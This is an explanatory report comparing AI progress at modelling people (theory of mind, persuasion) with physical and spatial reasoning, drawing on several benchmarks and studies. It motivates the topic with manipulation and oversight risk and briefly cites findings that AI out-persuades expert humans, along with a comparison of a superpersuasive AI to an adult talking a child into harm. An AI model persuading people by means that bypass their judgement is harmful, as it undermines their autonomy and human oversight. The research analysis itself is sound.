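# Will AI become good at modelling people before it becomes good at reasoning about the physical world?

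## What is being compared, and what would count as being ahead?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now argue a case, describe a photograph and plan a robot's movements, but these abilities have not improved at the same pace. One way to describe this unevenness is to compare social modelling with physical reasoning. Social modelling means representing and predicting people's beliefs, wishes and reactions, and using this to persuade or negotiate. Physical reasoning means working out where things are, how they fit and what will happen to them. Which of the two AI masters first matters for the risk of manipulation, which is influence by deception or by means that bypass a person's judgement. It also matters for human oversight, the work of checking, correcting or stopping what AI systems do.

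### The two groups of abilities

Moving house can require theory of mind, persuasion and negotiation. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and wishes to others and to predict their behaviour from them. If Ana puts the van keys in a drawer while her flatmate Ben is out, someone using theory of mind would predict that Ben will look on the hook where he left them. The flatmates use persuasion to get a reluctant friend to give up a Saturday to help, and negotiation to agree on a price with a hire firm that wants more than they want to pay.

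Intuitive physics consists of everyday expectations about objects, such as that unsupported things fall and hidden things still exist. The flatmates use it when they expect a lamp on top of a soft bag to topple when the van brakes. Spatial reasoning means judging positions, distances, rotations and what a scene looks like from another viewpoint. They use it to judge whether the sofa will turn the corner of the stairs. Planning with objects includes working out that the bed should go into the van last because it has to come out first.

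There is a better case for treating the social abilities as a natural group than the physical ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with people, divides human cognition into ten faculties. It groups theory of mind, persuasion and negotiation under social cognition, but spreads the physical abilities across several faculties. Intuitive physics and spatial problems go under problem solving, planning under executive functions, and knowledge of how objects behave under memory. The two sides also overlap, since predicting where Ben will look for the keys requires keeping track of where they have been. *Understanding World or Predicting Future* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2024) treats robotics and the simulation of societies as two applications of the same idea, a "world model" that a system uses to predict what comes next.

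### Planning a movement and making it

Physical reasoning does not include moving a body, since someone with both arms in plaster can still direct the loading of a van. Burnell and colleagues likewise class motor control as a form of output and separate the ability to execute an action from the ability to decide which action to attempt.

Engineers have built a similar division into AI systems. A language model is a system trained to predict text. A vision-language model also takes images or video. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which one component turns the image into lists of numbers, another converts those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. A robot model is trained specifically to control a robot's movements.

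Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London, which needs both of the last two. A vision-language model uses the itinerary and the weather forecast to choose a rain jacket. A robot model then fetches the jacket, in steps as small as closing the gripper. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes a later planning model that can delegate the movements to any robot model. The two abilities overlap somewhat, since the robot model in the suitcase example also does some reasoning about the geometry of the scene before it acts. Still, a planner that shuts the lid before the jacket is in has failed at physical reasoning, while a robot that drops the jacket has only failed to carry out a movement.

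Roboticists call the handling of objects "manipulation", but "object handling" avoids confusion with manipulating people. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI's object handling on a separate scale from problem solving and vision.

### Knowing about people and influencing them

The social side has a comparable division. In the classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a first-order question because it requires attributing one mental state. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" requires attributing two and is second-order. In both cases the test-taker is a spectator whose answer does not affect Sally.

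Persuasion can use social modelling in the full sense, when the persuader learns about a person and chooses arguments to suit them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet, where it helps to find out whether they care about animal welfare, worry about the environment or spend a lot of time cooking.

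An AI can also persuade people without finding out anything about them. Moore and colleagues point out that stock arguments, rhetorical technique or a heap of unfamiliar facts may be enough. In their experiments, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people but showed no evidence that it could plan around beliefs and wishes it had to discover for itself. A right answer about Sally doesn't establish much either, because a model can reach it without considering beliefs, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. A good score on either persuasion or theory of mind is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other, and any claim that AI is "good at people" has to specify which skill it means.

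### How developers train models and researchers test them

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of data. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the tendencies that earn a reward are strengthened. This is easiest where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding. Yu and colleagues note that spatial reasoning lacks such a clear signal. Improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. If so, how fast an ability improves depends partly on what developers decide to train.

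A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and it depends heavily on who takes it. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Researchers often use less rigorous baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes baselines that rely on whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online crowd workers, because the meaning of "human level" then changes with the sample.

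A benchmark is saturated when it has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap; a smaller result means more saturation. The paper also requires that scores be near the highest level anyone has observed. If the leading models have similar scores far below any plausible ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Models can also pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another, so reaching that baseline doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 showed saturation, but all 60 consist of text, so the count is little evidence about spatial tests that use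 images.

### Three senses of "ahead"

One ability can be ahead of another in level, meaning that models score higher on it today relative to the human baseline. It can be ahead in rate, meaning that their scores are improving faster relative to that baseline. Or it can be the first to reach a consequential threshold, where models become good enough to change something outside the test. For example, a campaign could replace its professional persuaders with a chatbot, or a removal firm could leave the loading plan to a machine.

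These senses come apart easily. Take two tests, one of social modelling and one of physical reasoning, each scored as the percentage of questions right, with a human baseline of 98 on both. All the figures in this example are invented. Models now score 80 on the social test and gain 4 points a year. On the physical test they score 60 and gain 9 points a year. Social modelling has the higher level and physical reasoning the faster rate. After *t* years the scores are equal when

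80 + 4*t* = 60 + 9*t*,

which gives *t* = 4, with both scores at 96.

Which ability reaches the threshold first depends on the score at which the consequences begin. Social modelling reaches 90 first, after 2.5 years against 3.3 for physical reasoning. But physical reasoning reaches the human baseline of 98 first, after 4.2 years against 4.5, even though social modelling leads for four years before that.

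The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that scores follow straight lines. If the lines continued for one more year, the physical score would reach 105 per cent, which is impossible. Romero and colleagues report that the success rates of AI systems tend to fall along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks become harder. If so, a model whose ability grows steadily would trace a similar curve over time on a fixed test, with its score rising more slowly as it nears the top.

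Suppose the first-year gains are the same, but the odds of a right answer, rather than the score, grow by a constant factor each year. In the first year, the social odds rise from 4 to 5.25, a factor of about 1.31, and the physical odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.23, a factor of about 1.48. The social odds start 2.67 times as high, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of about 1.13 each year, so the crossing comes after ln 2.67 ÷ ln 1.13, or roughly eight years, at a score of about 97. That is twice as long as in the earlier forecast, and a single year of data could not show which forecast was right because both predict the same first-year gains.

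### Why percentages on the two sides do not compare

The example used the same kind of score for both sides, which real tests seldom do. Many spatial tests consist of questions that a careful adult nearly always gets right, such as which of two boxes is closer to the door. The human baseline is then just under the maximum score, so even a model with far better spatial reasoning than any person can score only slightly higher. Researchers could avoid this ceiling by writing harder questions, such as packing puzzles that nobody can solve. Theory-of-mind questions with a single right answer, like the one about Sally, have the same ceiling.

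Persuasion has no answer key, so researchers measure the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in people's stated attitudes, in percentage points, compared with a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a language model, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Human persuaders can be scored on the same scale, but their score is not the upper limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI already scores higher than humans in text conversations, even when the humans are experts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares what a still more persuasive AI might do to an intelligent adult talking a child into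 something against the child's interest.

The audience limits how far persuasion can go. People who already agree completely cannot agree more, which is why the 2025 experiments began with issues that had moderate support. There may also be psychological limits to how far anyone will move, and people outside a paid study may not sit through a long political conversation. There is no reason to expect any of these limits to match what the best human persuader can achieve.

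Dividing every score by the human baseline does not solve the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people score 95 per cent on a spatial test and that expert persuaders shift attitudes by 8 points on a 100-point scale. The highest possible spatial score is then about 105 per cent of the human level. An audience that starts at 50 can move by up to 50 points, which is 625 per cent of the human level. A model at 104 per cent on the spatial test and 130 per cent on persuasion might look stronger at persuasion only because the spatial test leaves so little room above the human score.

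Expert ratings have a similar weakness. The OECD rates AI from 1 to 5 in each domain, where 5 means that a system replicates the full human ability. The levels in between are defined separately for each domain, based on that field's history and prospects, so a 2 in social interaction and a 2 in problem solving need not be equally far from human performance. The social scale also covers more than social modelling. In the November 2024 ratings, experts kept language models at level 2 partly because the models have no body.

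A common unit would make the two abilities easier to compare. Burnell and colleagues propose the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. This can be used for both persuasion and rotating shapes, but it stops being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample. Romero and colleagues grade tasks by how few people in the world would succeed at them. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. This scale extends further at the top, but so far they have left out every test item that needs a picture, which excludes much of spatial reasoning. Another unit based on human performance is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

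Even with a shared unit, the comparison only works if people agree on the right answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports frequent disagreement between human judgements and the single "correct" labels in a set of common AI benchmarks. In those cases, a model can lose marks for answering as most people would. The safest comparison gives the same people and the same models questions about people and about the physical world in the same format, though it still doesn't measure persuasion.

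## How do models score when one test covers both people and things?

Several research groups have tested the same models on questions about people and about the physical world, using the same format for both. The models date from 2019 to 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken them, so the scores are better evidence of which abilities lagged than of how good AI is now.

### Paired sentences about people and things

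*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests 11 kinds of everyday knowledge with 4,374 short items. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano stands in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The target sentence that places the piano on Ali's right fits the left turn, and the one that places it on Ali's left fits the right turn.

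A language model gives a probability to each word in view of the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole target sentence *T* after a context *C*, written P(*T* | *C*). The model earns full marks if

P(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > P(*T*₁ | *C*₂) and P(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > P(*T*₂ | *C*₁).

A model earns half marks if only one of these holds, so guessing scores 50 per cent on average. Because each comparison uses the same target in two contexts, a model can't gain marks just because one target is a more common sentence than the other.

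The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The best model scored 80 per cent overall, and people scored 95 per cent. The table gives the results by domain, from easiest to hardest for the models. The last column shows the gap between people and the average model in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

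| Domain | Sample inference | Average model | Best model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite to someone is respecting them | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 14.1 |
| Social properties | Someone dependable is trustworthy | 83.9 | 90.5 | 99.7 | 15.8 |
| Material dynamics | Fabric folds, liquid pours | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 9.5 |
| Social relations | Whoever pays the salary is the boss | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.2 | 23.1 |
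| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more does not have enough | 72.5 | 82.3 | 98.6 | 26.1 |
| Physical dynamics | A ball that rotates is rolling, not sliding | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 12.7 |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 29.2 |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves towards the ground | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 | 23.8 |
| Material properties | An object one can see through is transparent | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 | 25.2 |
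| Physical relations | An object that takes up more space is bigger | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 | 25.9 |
| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, B is right of A | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 34.3 |

The ranking mixes topics about people with topics about things. Models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, but the behaviour of fabric and liquids came third, ahead of questions about bosses, friends and enemies. Agent properties, which include what someone likes or prefers, came only seventh, although working out people's wishes is central to modelling people.

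People also did worse on the physical questions, which complicates the comparison. Some of their errors were real mistakes, as when many participants accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao would be to the south once Chao turned round. If agent properties count as social and quantities are left out, models averaged 79 per cent on the four social domains and 68 per cent on the six physical ones, but they trailed people by about 21 points on the social domains and 22 on the physical ones.

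The scores in that near-tie include the 50 per cent that a model can get by guessing. It is fairer to measure how far models had moved from that level towards the human score. They had covered 58 per cent of the distance on the social domains and 46 per cent on the physical ones, which is a moderate lead for the social side.

Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether wording explained the differences between domains. The domain still made a difference after they controlled for sentence length, word frequency and the type of contrast in each item. Spatial and physical relations remained the hardest, but material dynamics replaced social interactions as the easiest.

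The researchers also tried a crude baseline that ignores word order and measures only how closely the words in two sentences are related. It did badly overall, but the language models tended to do better where it did better, while people showed no such tendency. So the models were probably relying partly on associations between words, such as "liquid" and "pour" or "polite" and "respect". These associations are little help in telling left from right.

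People and models took slightly different tests. People rated how much sense each combination made on a scale from 1 to 5, while the models' scores were calculated from probabilities. When the researchers gave the models the rating task instead, nearly all did worse, and some gave the same number every time. Small differences between domains mean little, because changing the names and objects in the items moved two models' overall scores by about 7 points.

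### Twelve abilities tested with pictures

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests 230 vision-language models on CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about images and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities that children acquire between infancy and adolescence. In a test of object permanence, for example, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

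The table shows the percentage of questions that people and two OpenAI models from 2024 answered correctly. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The results are ordered from GPT-4o's best relative to people to its worst.

| Ability | GPT-4o | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 97 | 98 | 92 |
| Understanding intentions | 85 | 88 | 82 |
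| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 87 | 79 | 86 |
| Judging positions and distances | 68 | 61 | 76 |
| Knowing that size, shape and colour stay constant when appearances change | 81 | 88 | 91 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Sorting things into categories and sequences | 58 | 75 | 72 |
| Recognizing a partly hidden object as one object | 63 | 64 | 79 |
| Knowing that quantities survive a change of shape or container | 70 | 78 | 89 |
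| Intuitive physics | 59 | 75 | 92 |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 53 | 57 | 88 |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | 43 | 55 | 92 |

Whether GPT-4o seems better at social than physical reasoning depends on which physical ability is compared. It beat people by 3 points on understanding intentions and trailed them by 33 on intuitive physics, but it beat them by 5 on tool use, which is also physical. It also did fairly well at mechanical reasoning, which covers how the parts of a system act on one another. Since understanding intentions is the only clearly social ability of the 12 tested, CoreCognition is much better at showing how uneven physical reasoning is than at measuring social modelling.

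Li and colleagues sort the abilities by the age at which children acquire them. Models generally did better on those that come late, such as tool use, than on those that come early, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist. Age of acquisition describes the results better than a division into people and things, although GPT-4o did well at seeing where objects end, which is one of the earliest abilities.

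High scores can also overstate what a model understands. The researchers altered the images in 45 of the questions to reverse the correct answer. GPT-4o did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that it had relied on the images' resemblance to familiar pictures.

In the paper's main table, the columns for seven of the 30 models appear to be in the wrong order. Those seven models score between 24 and 35 on intentions and between 55 and 83 on viewpoint-taking. The other 23 show roughly the reverse, scoring 52 to 88 on intentions and 25 to 55 on viewpoint-taking. The seven models' high viewpoint scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's finding that reasoning models did worse at viewpoint-taking than comparable ordinary models. The results for GPT-4o and o1 do not have this problem. The human scores are approximate, since the paper describes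 collecting answers from only 20 crowd workers.

### Is seeing from another's viewpoint social or spatial?

GPT-4o scored worst on viewpoint-taking, the ability that is hardest to classify as being about people or things. In psychologist Jean Piaget's classic test of it, a child looks at a model of three mountains and works out what someone sitting on another side would see. Li and colleagues describe the ability as important both for understanding the physical world and for dealing with people. The OECD treats it as social and puts describing a scene from another's perspective at the top level of its scale for social interaction.

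Which side looks stronger in the CoreCognition results depends on whether viewpoint-taking counts as physical or social. If it counts as physical, GPT-4o scores 3 points above people on the social side and, on average, 17 points below them on the physical side. If it counts as social, GPT-4o scores 23 points below people on the social side and 14 points below them on the physical side. These figures exclude sorting into categories, which belongs to neither side.

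Piaget's task can reasonably be treated as spatial, because the answer would be the same if a camera replaced the other person, so the task does not require attributing any beliefs or wishes. Viewpoint-taking becomes part of social modelling when someone uses it to work out what another person knows. If Ana moves the van keys from a hook to a drawer while Ben is in the room, but a cupboard blocks his view, he will still expect to find them on the hook. Predicting this takes geometry to work out what Ben could see, then theory of mind to work out what he believes. A written story would usually mention that Ben could not see the drawer, whereas a model looking at a picture has to work it out.

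Taking another person's viewpoint and understanding their intentions seem less closely linked in models than in people. Li and colleagues argue that in human development, understanding intentions depends largely on understanding other people's perspectives. But the models' viewpoint-taking scores were only weakly related to their scores on other abilities, including understanding intentions. So a model could be good at recognizing what someone in a picture is trying to do but poor at working out what that person can see.

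Larger models also did worse at viewpoint-taking. The researchers suggest that larger models have a stronger egocentric bias, meaning that they answer from the viewpoint of the image itself rather than that of the person in it. To measure the benefit of size for each ability, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of models of different sizes and took its slope. Larger models did clearly better at the late-developing abilities, but the benefit was significantly smaller for seven of the nine abilities that develop earlier.

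This explanation is a conjecture, and the slope compares different models rather than following one line of models over time. If the calculation also used the misordered values from the main table, the slope could be wrong. o1 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on viewpoint-taking, so improvement seems possible, but the result suggests that developers could not count on size alone to fix the problem.

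### Subject matter or format?

Test format can't fully explain why models score higher on social reasoning than on physical reasoning. Researchers often test theory of mind with written stories and spatial reasoning with images, so if models read better than they see, comparing the two will exaggerate the lead of social modelling. But Ivanova and colleagues used only text, and models still scored lowest on spatial relations. Li and colleagues used images or video throughout, and GPT-4o still did much better on intentions than on intuitive physics.

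In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) also used images to test models on both people and things, but did not find that the models did better on people. The five models included OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. To test intuitive physics, they showed the models photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks and asked whether each one was stable. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and none of the others reliably beat chance. People were right only 66 per cent of the time, so even the human baseline was not far above chance.

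One test of intuitive psychology used simple drawings of two figures on a grid. The red figure is trying to reach a star, and the blue figure pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. The models rated how likely it was that blue was helping. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared these ratings with human ratings using a regression coefficient, which is near 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.93 when people were compared with one another, 0.19 for the best model, and −0.25 for Claude 3 Opus, whose ratings tended slightly in the wrong direction.

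In another test, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and the route gives clues to which terrain is tiring and which package the astronaut wants. Here too, the models' judgements were only weakly related to people's.

These results do not show that the models lacked knowledge of people, because GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus had trouble even counting the boxes in the helping-and-hindering drawings, which never had more than three. A model that cannot tell where the boxes are is unlikely to work out why someone is pushing one. The researchers expected models to do better with realistic images of people.

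A cleaner test would present the same scenarios in words and in pictures, half of them about people and half about objects. None of these three studies did that. Their results fit the idea that scores depend mostly on whether a model can answer by recognizing something familiar or has to keep track of a particular layout. Recognition may be enough to see what a hammer is for, or that someone reaching for a cup wants a drink. It is less useful for working out where the piano is after Ali turns, or whether the blue figure has just blocked the red one's only route. If this is right, some questions about people should be as hard for models as questions about space.

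### When understanding people requires physics

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied scenes of this kind in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They made 500 short animations in which two simple shapes move among walls and objects. In one, the shapes want to take a circle to a corner, but the green shape is too big to get past a barrier. The red shape brings the circle round to the green one, and they carry it the rest of the way together. A viewer who doesn't notice that the green shape is too big will find it harder to see why the red shape first moved the circle alone.

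The researchers asked 200 people to identify each shape's goal from 36 possibilities and to say whether the two shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On the 100 test animations, people correctly identified 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest general-purpose model in any of these studies, did worse than people. It had particular trouble when both shapes wanted the same object and pulled it in different directions. Ying and colleagues think weak physical common sense may be part of the reason.

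They also built a model, SIMPLE, which combines a physics simulator with a planner. It tries out possible goals, relationships and strengths for the two shapes, simulates how they would then move, and favours the combinations that best match the animation. Its judgements about goals correlated with people's at 0.82, compared with less than 0.6 for the alternatives, including Gemini. SIMPLE had an advantage, because it used the same kind of simulation that had produced the animations.

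A version that planned in a similar way but ignored forces, sizes and strengths is a more informative comparison. It could often tell that two shapes with unrelated goals were neutral towards each other, but it identified only 35 per cent of their individual goals. Knowing roughly who is near what may be enough to judge a relationship, but identifying someone's goal can depend on knowing what they are physically able to do.

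In scenes like these, better physical reasoning would also improve social modelling, so it makes little sense to ask which will come first. How far this extends beyond moving shapes is uncertain, because much social modelling takes place in conversation, which doesn't require judging whether an object will fit through a gap.

### Why the OECD's experts saw a tie

Expert ratings differ from the test scores. As of November 2024, the OECD's experts put AI at level 2 of 5 for both social interaction and object handling. At that level, a robot can handle objects of various shapes, including moderately pliable ones, in a controlled setting with little clutter when speed does not matter. The typical example is a robotic arm in a factory.

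The models' lack of a body is only one reason for their social rating. The OECD's experts also considered social memory, identity, communication, emotional skills, social perception and social problem solving. They judged GPT-4o to have a strong social memory but no sense of identity and only limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO reached the same level. It has a body, a basic identity and some social perception, but is worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

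A scale for social modelling alone would leave out embodiment and identity, and might well have placed GPT-4o higher, though not necessarily much higher, since the experts also concluded that AI lacked theory of mind. But the description of level 3 on the framework's language scale includes some social reasoning, and the experts put the best language models at that level. The OECD ratings therefore do not provide a single measure of how well AI understands people.

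Object handling also differs from physical reasoning, which the OECD's problem-solving scale matches most closely. AI was at level 2 on that scale too. The experts named reasoning about objects in space as a remaining weakness, but the scale also covers social problems, and its description of level 3 includes theory of mind. The tie is also weak evidence because all nine of the OECD's ratings were at level 2 or 3. The OECD attributes this partly to how it built the scales, with past achievements at the bottom and remaining challenges at the top.

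In 2026 the OECD estimated how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs had the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The gaps were larger for work that relies on judgement, social interaction, interpretation or non-standardized physical activity. Sales staff deal with people and production workers with objects, yet both were among the groups closest to AI's current abilities. How routine a job is may therefore matter more than whether it involves people or things. However, the estimate uses the OECD's own scales, so it cannot independently confirm that AI handles people and things about equally well.

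## How well do models track what people believe and want?

Most research on how well language models understand people starts from the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker predicts where Sally will look for it. This requires noting who was present for each event, working out what Sally last saw, and setting aside one's own knowledge of where the marble is now. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) explains why the belief has to be false. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a test-taker who ignored her beliefs and named the marble's real location would also be right.

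### Beliefs about beliefs

The questions get harder when one belief is about another. Suppose Ben leaves the van keys on a hook and Ana moves them to a drawer. In the first version of the story, Ben is out. In the second, he watches through a window without Ana noticing. In the third, Ana notices him watching, but he doesn't realize that she has.

| Version | First order: where does Ben think the keys are? | Second order: where does Ana think Ben thinks they are? | Third order: where does Ben think Ana thinks he thinks they are? |
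|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is out | Hook | Hook | Hook |
| Ben secretly watches | Drawer | Hook | Hook |
| Ana secretly notices him watching | Drawer | Drawer | Hook |

Each twist corrects one mistake and creates another a level higher. Ben is wrong about the keys in the first version, Ana is wrong about Ben in the second, and Ben is wrong about Ana in the third.

### Stories on which models match adults

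*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested how many levels models can handle. The researchers wrote seven short stories about subjects such as workplace competition and infidelity. Each came with 20 true-or-false statements, half about nested mental states and half about facts in the story, to check comprehension. The researchers count the reader's own judgement as the first mental state, so the question about Sally is second-order on their scale, and their sixth order is the table's fifth.

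The human baseline came from 29,259 responses by adults in the UK, each to a single statement. People got 90.4 per cent of the mental-state statements right, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 88.6 per cent and Google's Flan-PaLM 84.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. The human score is based on the majority answer to each statement. A majority is usually right more often than its average member, so GPT-4's near-tie is more impressive than it would be against a typical person's score.

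The paper's own test found no significant difference between GPT-4 and people at the sixth order, despite its most striking claim, that GPT-4 did better there (92.9 per cent against 82.1). The only significant difference was at the fifth order, where people scored 98.2 per cent and GPT-4 82.1. Each order had only 14 statements, so a few items could change the result. The firmer finding is that GPT-4 roughly matched people across all orders by January 2024.

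Models might pass such tests because their training data contains many similar stories. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that apparently trivial changes to false-belief stories made GPT-3 fail. Ullman's versions may now be in newer models' training data, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on the same principles. In one, a box of toys with see-through sides is labelled "nike shoes". The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched on and off, and scored explanations as well as answers.

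On five of the seven altered stories, the reasoning models scored between 85 and 100 per cent. Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without. Almost all of the models failed on the other two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back he should see the flower at once, but every model answered that he would look on the chest.

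de Haan and colleagues think that this requires picturing the scene. The wording may also be to blame, since the story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which invites the classic answer. Without human scores for the altered stories, it is hard to tell how many people would make the same mistake.

Reasoning models can also give the classic false-belief answer when a character's belief is true. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a 2025 study that used a set of reworded Sally-type stories. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered every question about false beliefs, but only 36 per cent of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, correctly answered 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. Averaged over both kinds of question, o1-preview led by less than 9 percentage points.

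### Three years of progress on one test

FANToM, a benchmark that Kim, Sclar and colleagues released in 2023, uses conversations instead of stories. People join and leave, so they miss some of what the others say. The model has to state what a participant believes, list everyone who could answer a question, and list everyone who has access to a piece of information. On the strictest measure, it gets credit only if it answers every question about the same piece of information correctly. In *CogRSI* (2026), a paper on reasoning strategies for language models, one model scored 52.9 on FANToM's belief questions but 4.3 on the strictest measure.

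GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3, compared with 87.5 for people. o1-preview, from 2024, later scored 44.4. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all scored above 60. GPT-5.5 had closed about 73 per cent of the 2023 gap between GPT-4 and people. The comparison is not exact, because the rerun used only a fifth of the benchmark and a language model marked the answers, whereas the original used simpler automatic scoring.

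Models in the rerun did much better at choosing between two possible beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a latecomer as knowing about a trip that another participant had described before he arrived. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left people off its lists unless the conversation stated that they had understood. Humans scored about the same on every type of question, which suggests they answered them all from a single picture of who knew what. Some of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, a man mistakes a newcomer for someone who was there earlier, and the official answer doesn't account for his mistake.

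Better prompting can remove many of the errors on the belief questions alone. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a method that leads a model recursively through the characters' perspectives, and it reached 97.5 per cent on 324 of these questions. Answering only the belief questions is a much easier standard than the strict measure, but the result suggests that models often fail to use an ability they have.

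### Inferring a belief without using it

The same problem is clearer in SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to a supermarket till. Gu and colleagues asked 21 models whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay or report it. They then told the models that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The stories never say that the character is unaware of the problem, so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can.

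The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.

| Model | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories did well on all three types, and their scores fell much less from the first type to the last. GPT-4o's 15.3 per cent is far below what random guessing would score, because it consistently judged people as if they had the information it had been given. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when the researchers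 told it to think step by step.

Three leading models never scored above 30 per cent on any of the reworded versions that Gu and colleagues tried, so the low scores probably aren't due only to the ambiguity of "reasonable", which could refer just to whether paying for mouldy crisps is a bad outcome. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity.

Reminding the models of their own answers about what the character knew helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour questions and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement questions. GPT-4o improved too, but still scored only 42.2 per cent on judgement. When the prompt also told the models to think carefully about what each person is aware of, both of them and Llama 3.1-405B averaged between 94 and 97 per cent over the three types of question. So the models could connect beliefs with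 actions, but often only with a hint in the prompt.

The model in *CogRSI* still scored higher on behaviour (65.3) than on judgement (38.6). Prompting it to reason in steps raised the scores to 78.0 and 58.9.

### What people can see and what they want

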